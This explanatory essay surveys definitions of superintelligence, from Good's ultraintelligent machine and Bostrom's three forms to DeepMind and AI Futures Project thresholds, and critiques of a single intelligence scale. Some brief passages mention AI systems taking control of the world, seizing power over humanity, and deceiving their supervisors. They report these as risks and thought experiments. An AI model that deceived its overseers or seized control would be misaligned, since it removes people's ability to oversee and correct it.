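# Superintelligence as a framing concept: its meaning, its disputed feasibility and its uses

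## What does "superintelligence" mean, and where does the word come from?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that thinks far better than any human in nearly every activity where thinking matters. Most people who write about it mean a machine, which they call artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published a first version in the late 1990s and popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

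Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build such a system. In 2026 they also disagree about whether someone already has, and much of that disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means.

### Some basic terms

A narrow system performs well in one domain or a few. A chess program on a phone can beat the phone's owner but cannot write a text message. An agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to pursue a goal, while other programs only answer questions. For example, an agent asked to get someone to Leeds by noon on Friday compares the trains, buys a ticket and rebooks if the operator cancels the service.

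Human level means performance equal to that of some group of people, so the phrase is only definite once the speaker names the group. A translation app can match a tourist with two years of evening classes but fall well short of a court interpreter. Superhuman means better than the named group at a specific task, as a pocket calculator is better than any accountant at long division. Some researchers attach numerical thresholds to these terms. A system's capability profile lists its level in each domain, and the profile is uneven when some levels are far above human level and others are below it.

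Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. An example would be an AI that could work as a remote colleague, reconciling the accounts one day and calming an angry customer the next, without a new program for each task. People no longer agree on what would count as AGI. Toner (2026) argues that the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT fell short of human level in most ways, but it was clearly general in a sense that no AI system had been before large language models. Some people used "AGI" to mean this generality, while others used it to mean human-level ability. The term "superintelligence" has since become ambiguous in much the same way.

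### Turing, Good and the ultraintelligent machine

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He added that even if people kept such machines in their place, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, humans as a species ought to feel greatly humbled. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites another passage from the same year in which Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

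I. J. Good, the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a specific mechanism. Muehlhauser dates Good's first version to 1959. The famous version was published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) and grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

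Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

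The passage, which Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", is elegant, but the proof has a gap. Chalmers (2010) helps to show where by restating the argument more carefully in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's idea. In his version, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The second can do the same by similar reasoning, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

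Even if all of that is true, the sequence may not climb very far. Suppose intelligence can be measured as a number. The first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine surpasses its maker, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion needs gains that hold up from one generation to the next. Good's definition guarantees a better designer, but not that the design problem stays equally easy as the machines improve, and forecasters still disagree about whether it would.

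In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that if processors double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs take over designing them, then each doubling also speeds up the designers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series adds up to four years, by which time speed has in theory become infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and says that it and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He also grants that the laws of physics would stop both short of infinity. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave these ideas the name "singularity". In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he insisted that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

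The abstract of Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not predicting disaster at the time. His guess that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was a good one, but he was wrong to guess that it would arrive by 2000.

### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Good wrote about machines, but Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence more broadly as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a machine that was brilliant at proving theorems but always misread people would not qualify. The intellect could take any physical form, including a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue,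 and it would not have to be conscious.

Companies and the scientific community do not qualify as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denies that they are intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single human brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The definition that most people now quote comes from the 2014 book, which calls an intellect a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, acknowledges that this definition is vague. The 1998 definition referred to the best human brains, while this one refers only to "humans", although readers generally take the comparison to be with the best individual in each field. The book uses a separate term, "strong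 superintelligence", for a level of intellect vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined.

The word "virtually" is needed because some tasks leave no room to outperform humans. In noughts and crosses, perfect play always leads to a draw, so no intellect can beat a careful child. *Superintelligent*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, covers such cases by requiring performance that is either well above all humans or the best possible. The entry also explains that "superintelligent" does not mean "all-knowing". A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too low, because the superintelligence would already have taken into account any reason a human could give for thinking so.

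The 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a post to a mailing list, gives the example of a human brain copied onto a computer and run a thousand times faster than the original. The world would seem a thousand times slower to the copy, which could do nearly three years of thinking in one day.

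A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo on an online forum, requires the group's performance to vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies fail this condition because they don't perform well enough, whereas the 1998 definition excluded them as the wrong kind of thing. Such a group improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parallel parts.

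A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's entry *Quality superintelligence*. The FAQ uses dogs as a comparison. Speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one, and by the same reasoning there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed.

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to this chapter, compares the three forms to ways of being a better baker, who can bake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. It illustrates the difference between the first two with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would alone. It is much less clear what ten times the quality would mean. According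 to the book, the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but any of them could in time produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

Not everyone accepts that speed belongs on the list. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. By that definition, the copied brain running a thousand times faster is exactly as intelligent as the person it came from. In his own early writing, Bostrom called such a brain "weak superintelligence" and warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut. Whether the difference matters depends on the task. Against a deadline, a competent engineer with a thousand times as many hours is as good as a genius, but the extra hours don't help with a problem that the engineer would never solve.

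### Chalmers's ladder

Chalmers defined three levels of artificial intelligence so that he could set out Good's argument as premises and a conclusion. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

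Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. It concludes that there will be AI++. The rough timescale is centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour to avoid disputes about consciousness. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

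The ladder adds to the earlier definitions a distinction between being ahead and being far ahead. A machine modestly better than the leading specialist in every field would stand on the second rung, a long way below the third. Whether it would meet Bostrom's definition depends on how strictly one reads "greatly". The mouse comparison specifies how far ahead the third rung is, but only if mice, people and machines all fall on one scale of intelligence. Chalmers says openly that he assumes this for simplicity.

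### The strict and the loose sense

Good, Bostrom and Chalmers differ over how far a superintelligence must surpass humans and over what counts as better, but all three use the concept in its strict sense, of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This sense remains common. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, and says the heads of OpenAI and Meta expect one in the coming years. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, defines superintelligence slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

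In the loose sense, a superintelligence is an AI that is at human level in general and superhuman in some domains. *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that such AI already exists, and supports the claim with some history. A century ago, according to the essay, people would have counted fast calculation and a large memory as parts of intelligence. When computers came to exceed everyone at both, people still didn't call them intelligent, because their abilities were so narrow. They reserved the word for what machines still could not do, such as logical reasoning and conversation in ordinary language. Once machines can do those things too, narrowness is no longer a reason to withhold the word.

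Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in late 2025, shows how far apart the two senses are. Enthusiasts said that models of that generation could discuss almost anything, write poetry, and solve mathematical problems that most people could not begin. A software developer who worked with Opus 4.5 replied that it could do perhaps half of the job and was incapable of the other half. There is a good case that superintelligence existed by then in the loose sense, which takes the median adult as the reference group. In the strict sense it plainly did not, because a system that fails at half of one ordinary profession does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether superintelligence existed. Later models do more of a developer's work, but the ambiguity remains.

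The distinction matters because people attach consequences to the word. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin's remark that superintelligence arrived and that hardly anyone noticed, "because it turned out to be kind of incremental". This is reasonable, and perhaps true, if the word is used in the loose sense, but it would be absurd as a comment on Good's machine, since the last invention that people ever need to make could hardly be incremental. Anyone who concludes from the remark that the old warnings were exaggerated has switched from the loose sense to Good's.

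Arguing for the loose sense, a writer published in Asia Times maintains that today's AI "is already superintelligent" and bets that it could take control of the Earth now if it also had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated chain of AI production. Robots and factories are resources, which an intellect of any power could lack. But long-term memory is a cognitive ability that nearly every adult has, so under the strict definition its absence would count heavily against calling the system superintelligent.

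### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

The drift in meaning set off an argument on an online forum used by AI safety researchers. One contributor had noticed that some people used "superintelligence" for an AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity, while others now applied it to systems that are very good at certain coding tasks but still lose focus or fail to generalise. The contributor advised people to stop defending the plain word, arguing that popular terms get diluted and that anyone who wants to protect a particular concept should give it a name too clumsy for casual use. The contributor proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI able to outthink humanity as a whole in strategy.

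The advice came from a practical worry. Most of the systems researchers study in the coming years are likely to be somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, so a researcher who insists that the word covers only the extreme case will spend many conversations correcting people.

Others replied that the established meaning was good and that people should not give it up so quickly. One cited Bostrom's definition and could not recall anyone, until very recently, using the word for a system that beats most people at specific tasks. This writer asked whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, or a calculator would count as a superintelligence. Another agreed that finer distinctions would be useful, such as between an AI smarter than the smartest person and one smarter than all of humanity combined, but denied that existing AI was superintelligent on any serious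 reading. That writer saw the retreat from the established meaning as a response to social media hype, which people trying to think clearly could ignore.

Another objection applied more to the new term than to the old one. Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on the defences it meets as well as on its intelligence. A system no smarter than a capable person might seize power in a badly defended world, while a much smarter one might fail in a well-defended world. "Overwhelming" therefore describes both a mind and its surroundings. The term's proposer accepted this and considered it a merit, because people can avoid the disaster either by not building AI of a given power or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

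Every definition from 1965 to 2014 supports the defenders of the old meaning, and the loose sense came later. The proposer, however, was predicting how the word would be used, and the spread of the loose sense since then has partly confirmed that prediction. A workable compromise is to use "superintelligence" on its own, and the abbreviation ASI, only for the strict sense, and to add "in the loose sense" when that is meant.

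### What a framing concept is

In the strict sense, "superintelligence" may describe nothing that exists, and possibly nothing that ever will. It can still be useful as a framing concept, which shapes the questions people ask and the cases they compare, whether or not anything fits it. Bostrom's book contains a clear example in the ideal Bayesian agent, an imaginary decision-maker that revises every belief exactly as the laws of probability require and then picks the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build one, but, as the reading group's guide points out, it is useful as a standard for judging imperfect agents. Without it, a real agent's errors would be hard to identify.

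"Superintelligence" can serve in a similar way. It directs attention to questions that seldom come up about a chess program, such as how people could check the work of a system that understands the work better than they do. It can also encourage carelessness, which Yudkowsky, who uses the concept heavily, warns against. He describes superintelligence as a limit state that a long period of progress might approach, and he expects many of the problems associated with it to appear well before that limit. He writes that assuming a superintelligence is usually sufficient for an argument about such problems but rarely necessary. For example, a machine that can deceive its supervisors has to be better than they are at deception, but it could be mediocre at everything else.

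## Where do researchers draw the line between human-level and superhuman?

Bostrom's definition requires an intellect to "greatly exceed" human performance but does not specify how to test whether a machine does. A program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs might beat dermatologists who have two minutes per photograph, but lose to the same dermatologists when they have an hour and reference books. The result also depends on which conditions the test includes and whether a lead of one percentage point is enough. A definition that people could apply as a test therefore has to specify the tasks, the group of humans, the margin of victory, and the time and tools each side may use.

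Everyday talk about AI usually leaves the line between human-level and superhuman undefined. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) responds to the phrase "human-level AI" by asking "which humans, and at which capabilities"? Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who want different things. Several groups have tried to define the line more exactly, but they put it in different places.

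### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known scheme comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or the range of tasks it does that well. The researchers combined the two in a grid and placed the systems of 2023 on it.

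| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers hired online for small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
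| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Stockfish, a chess engine | None yet; a system here would be an ASI |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group. From level 2 upwards, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is stricter than a comparison with all adults, since a program that outperforms 95 per cent of all adults at Latin may still do worse than most people who can read it.

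Morris and colleagues do not always follow this rule. They put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general. It would probably rank lower against people who draw well.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding in 2023 but only Emerging at most other things, so it counted as an Emerging AGI. The grid also shows how far apart rival definitions of AGI are. People who said in 2023 that language models were already AGIs meant something like level 1. Many older conceptions fit level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits level 4.

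The ASI cell does not specify how far a system must outperform humans. A system slightly better than the best person at nearly every cognitive task would qualify, whereas Bostrom would require a large margin. The cell also covers skills that humans lack, such as talking with animals. Any success at these outperforms all humans, so a program that understood one birdsong in fifty would be superhuman at that skill, and the percentile would not measure how good it was.

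The standard "better than 100% of humans" still needs a rule about how reliably a system must outperform them. Morris and colleagues rank Deep Blue one level below Stockfish, although Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Kasparov won one of the six games and drew three, so whether Deep Blue outperformed him depends on whether one counts the match or the individual games. Morris and colleagues call their rankings approximate and say that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks.

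They left open which tasks such a set should include, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also left the question of tools to be settled task by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it has reached it, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

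The generality axis is cruder than the performance axis because it has only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers five grades of generality instead. Grades might help to classify an AI that could do all the paperwork of a law office and nothing else, since it fits neither category well.

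### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they use this reference group for every task. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of cognitive test data. They divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

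GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The ten domains have equal weight, so a system that scores zero in this one can reach at most 90 per cent, even with perfect marks in the other nine.

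*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for specifying its reference group. But it finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system that performs well when prompted meets the standard.

The score from Hendrycks and colleagues does little to identify superintelligence, because it stops at the human level. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics show that it passed the tests set for an educated adult, but a much better system would get the same marks. The researchers intended this limit because they wanted to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system with the combined skills of all educated people would already be superhuman.

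*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from DeepMind, extends the scale upwards. It would give the same tasks, instructions and access to tools to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The AI would receive a percentile for each of ten mental faculties, but no overall score. The faculties include social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The proposal leaves out speed, which partly depends on hardware, and recommends measuring it separately.

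A system's rating depends heavily on the sample of people it is compared with. A system at the 60th percentile of this group in chemistry outperforms most people who finished school, but it would probably do worse than nearly every working chemist. On the grid by Morris and colleagues, which would compare it with people who have the skill, the same system might not even rate as Competent.

Although a representative sample is a good way to find the middle of the human range, it is a poor way to find the upper end, which is the part that matters for superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but that this result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it. They considered requiring the system to beat the best score in the sample, and noted that the accuracy of a maximum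 is hard to judge. A sample of a thousand adults will probably include no leading mathematician, so a system could beat all thousand at mathematics and still be far behind the best person alive.

### Milestones for automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by the work an AI could take over. It wanted to predict how quickly AI would speed up its own development, so most of the milestones concern AI research, and they specify speed and cost as well as skill.

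The first was the superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined in *Timelines Forecast*. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget. Each copy must on average finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would therefore have 3,000 copies, each doing in a day what takes the best engineer a month. The tasks include running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

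*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher by applying the same multiples to the whole job of the best AI researcher. In both cases, "superhuman" refers to speed and the number of copies, since each copy only has to match the best person in quality.

To count as superintelligent, an AI researcher must exceed the best human researcher in quality by twice the gap between the best and the median. The forecasters measure this gap in doublings. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. The AI must then be four doublings above the best researcher, so its labour must be worth 16 times as much. An ASI must exceed humans by a similar margin at every cognitive task, and it is compared with people across a whole profession instead of one company.

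AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) revised these definitions at the end of the year. The superhuman AI researcher now only has to be as productive as a staff whose members were all as skilled as the top researcher, and no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The revision also added a milestone between the best humans and superintelligence, the "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its hypothetical test places the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company. After three months of preparation, the system must be able to automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States, but it need not do all those jobs at once, because there might not be enough computers.

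An ASI must be able to do the same jobs much better. Its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The forecasters now measure those leads in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. If the best human in a field is three standard deviations above the median, the ASI must be nine above it. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the median, and about one in nine billion billion is at least nine above it.

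No population is that large, so the definition relies on imagining candidates drawn from endless parallel Earths. It also replaces the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the median of everyone who took the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people happened to enter each profession and how good they were. This definition specifies the margin more exactly than any of the others, but at a level where there are no humans to measure.

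In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes its "automated coder" milestone as an AI good enough that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could judge this without a benchmark, but it might be slow to find out because nobody has to make the choice. The forecasters still treated the automated coder as a future event, and described the original superhuman coder as somewhat stronger.

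### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

The most demanding of these definitions comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the level called Competent AGI in the earlier grid. The charts in the AI Futures Project update instead use "AGI" for a system at least as good as the top experts.

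Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to have superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against a group of 30,000, the system would have to do better in one year than the experts could with 300,000 person-years of labour.

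This definition compares the system with an organisation because a company can run millions of copies of one model at the same time, and it is hard to say whether the result is an individual or a crowd. Nobody has to decide if the system must outperform humans in any arrangement, whether that is the best individual or a group of the best size. At chess that would be one grandmaster, because adding players soon stops helping, while for designing a new aircraft it would be thousands of engineers. Bostrom, in 1998, had to argue that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. This definition avoids the argument by including them among the human groups the system must outperform. Aguirre has a similar scale in mind when he writes that superintelligent systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

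The definition fixes human technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools, textbooks and schooling improve. A chess grandmaster who may consult Stockfish plays at least as well as Stockfish, so no chess engine would ever be superhuman compared with a human who has the latest tools. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The 2010 limit is meant to rule this out, and Genewein and colleagues assume that their imaginary experts could not build an ASI within the ten years. The assumption is reasonable because the real field of AI research had better computers every year of the 2010s and still had not built an ASI by 2020.

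They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would count as an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. This definition has the advantage of needing no fixed date, but they rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets the bar higher, possibly much higher, because people who use AI to extend their abilities might still add something to a system that was already far beyond any unaided organisation. Second, the name could mislead, because even if people could add nothing to a powerful ASI's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they find useful or worthwhile.

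Nobody can run the contest that this definition describes, and Genewein and colleagues offer the bar more as an illustration than as a protocol. They think of intelligence as a continuum, measured in theory by average performance across all computable tasks, and care more that AGI and ASI are far apart than about exactly where each begins. They say a system that equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, but would fall between AGI and ASI as they use the terms.

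### Four systems and five definitions

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same systems. Two of the four systems below are real kinds of program: a chess engine such as Stockfish, and a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

The other two systems are hypothetical. The uneven model is better than any living person at competition mathematics and at finding faults in software. On most other cognitive tasks it is at the 60th percentile of people with the relevant skill, but it negotiates badly and retains nothing it learned last week. The expert swarm is a million copies of one model. Each copy matches but does not surpass the best human expert in virtually every cognitive domain, and works many times faster. Together the copies make more progress on any problem in a year than a research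 field of 30,000 people would in ten.

| Definition | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | Uneven model | Expert swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | A collective superintelligence |
| Chalmers | Below AI | Below AI | Perhaps AI, but not AI+ | Probably AI+; AI++ is unclear |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman narrow AI | Superhuman narrow AI | Competent AGI, unless learning is compulsory | ASI if the swarm is one system; each copy is a Virtuoso AGI |
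| Genewein and colleagues | Neither AGI nor ASI | Neither AGI nor ASI | AGI, with the same doubt about learning | ASI |
| Loose sense | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |

Neither the chess engine nor the protein predictor is superintelligent under any of the five definitions, because each does only one thing. Only the grid takes into account that each does its one thing better than anyone alive. Even that judgment depends on how the comparison is set up. The protein predictor beats the world's top scientists at predicting a shape from the sequence alone, but scientists with a laboratory and enough time can measure the shape directly, and researchers judge the predictions against such measurements.

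The uneven model is a superintelligence under the loose definition but not under the strict ones. Researchers would also disagree about whether it is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 per cent, because of its memory, and so would not call it an AGI. Its 60th-percentile results would fall well short of the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI. It probably is an AGI by DeepMind's definition, though that depends on whether "most cognitive tasks" has to include learning. Published definitions therefore support calling the same model an AGI, not yet an AGI, or a superintelligence.

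The disagreement over the expert swarm is about what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI as a whole, including its built-in tools and any other AIs it can call on. They accept that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The swarm as a whole is an ASI on the grid and meets DeepMind's threshold, but a single copy only ties with the best human in each field. Chalmers would probably still rank a single copy above the most intelligent human, because no person is the best at everything. But he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and if extra copies don't count either, the swarm is no more intelligent than one of its members.

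A company with only ten copies of this model would not have an ASI by DeepMind's definition, since ten experts cannot outdo a research field even if they work quickly. If the company bought enough computers to run a million copies, it would have an ASI, even though the model would be no smarter.

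## Does it make sense to call a machine more intelligent than people in general?

Every definition of superintelligence compares a machine's intelligence with people's, which assumes that both can be measured on a single scale. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so the phrase "smarter than humans" means nothing. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. There is little reason to expect a single scale to work for people and machines if it does not work for these animals.

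People may find it natural to rank minds on a single scale because something like that scale exists among humans. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this correlation as a single quantity called *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain why the correlation does not carry over to machines. A programmer could write a separate routine for each type of question on an IQ test, such as number sequences or verbal analogies. The resulting program might get a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else.

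### Specialised minds and the no-free-lunch theorems

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related objection in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that all intelligence is specialised to a particular body and environment, and doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive for more than a few days on the sea floor. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

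Suppose, for example, that a program sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. Two of them, 0000 and 0001, begin with 000, so whichever digit the program guesses after seeing 000, it is right about one sequence and wrong about the other. The same is true of the other seven openings, so every program, however clever, is right about exactly 8 of the 16 sequences.

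The result depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. Nearly all longer sequences have no pattern, so counting them equally describes a world in which learning from experience is pointless. If that were the right way to compare minds, no person would be more intelligent than a slug. The theorems rule out a mind that is better than others at every conceivable problem, but a mind could still be better than people at the problems people actually face, because those are a small and highly patterned selection.

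Kelly makes the same argument in engineering terms. Every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, as a Swiss Army knife does. That may be true, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people. It could lose every game of chess to Stockfish and still beat every grandmaster, and it could also use Stockfish to choose its moves.

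Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also doubt that humans are truly general, and want AI research to pursue specialisation. Yet they propose aiming for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. This goal doesn't require generality, but it still depends on comparing machines with people. Kelly makes the same kind of comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". His prediction may turn out to be right, but it could not be right or wrong if the comparison had no meaning.

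### Being better at everything

IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* accepts most of Kelly's premise, agreeing that people cannot be strictly ranked by intelligence and that comparing AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with Google's search engine is quite meaningless. But it argues that a machine could exceed humans in all the relevant dimensions at once.

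Decision theorists call this relation dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. The table gives made-up scores out of 100 for a human professional and two machines.

| Domain | Professional | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 95 | 60 |
| Programming | 50 | 90 | 55 |
| Writing | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 40 | 75 |
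| Learning on the job | 80 | 20 | 85 |
| *Average, technical weights* | 57 | 75.5 | 63.5 |
| *Average, social weights* | 67 | 50.5 | 72.5 |

The technical weights are 30 per cent each for mathematics and programming, 20 for writing, and 10 each for negotiation and learning. The social weights keep writing at 20 per cent but give 10 each to mathematics and programming and 30 each to negotiation and learning. Machine A is far ahead of the professional on the technical weights and far behind on the social ones. As Kelly says, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer unless we specify how much each domain counts.

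Machine B is ahead of the professional on both sets of weights, and would be on any other. It leads by 10 points in mathematics and 5 in everything else, so its average lead must be between 5 and 10. Because it is better in every domain, the comparison requires neither scores out of 100 nor a decision about how many points of negotiation are worth one point of mathematics.

The two machines cannot be ranked against each other, because A scores higher when technical abilities are given more weight and B scores higher when social abilities are. "More intelligent than" therefore applies to some pairs but not others. Kelly's animal examples show that many pairs cannot be ranked, which is a good reason not to draw intelligence as a line on a graph. But the claim that a machine is more intelligent than people requires only that the machine can be ranked against people.

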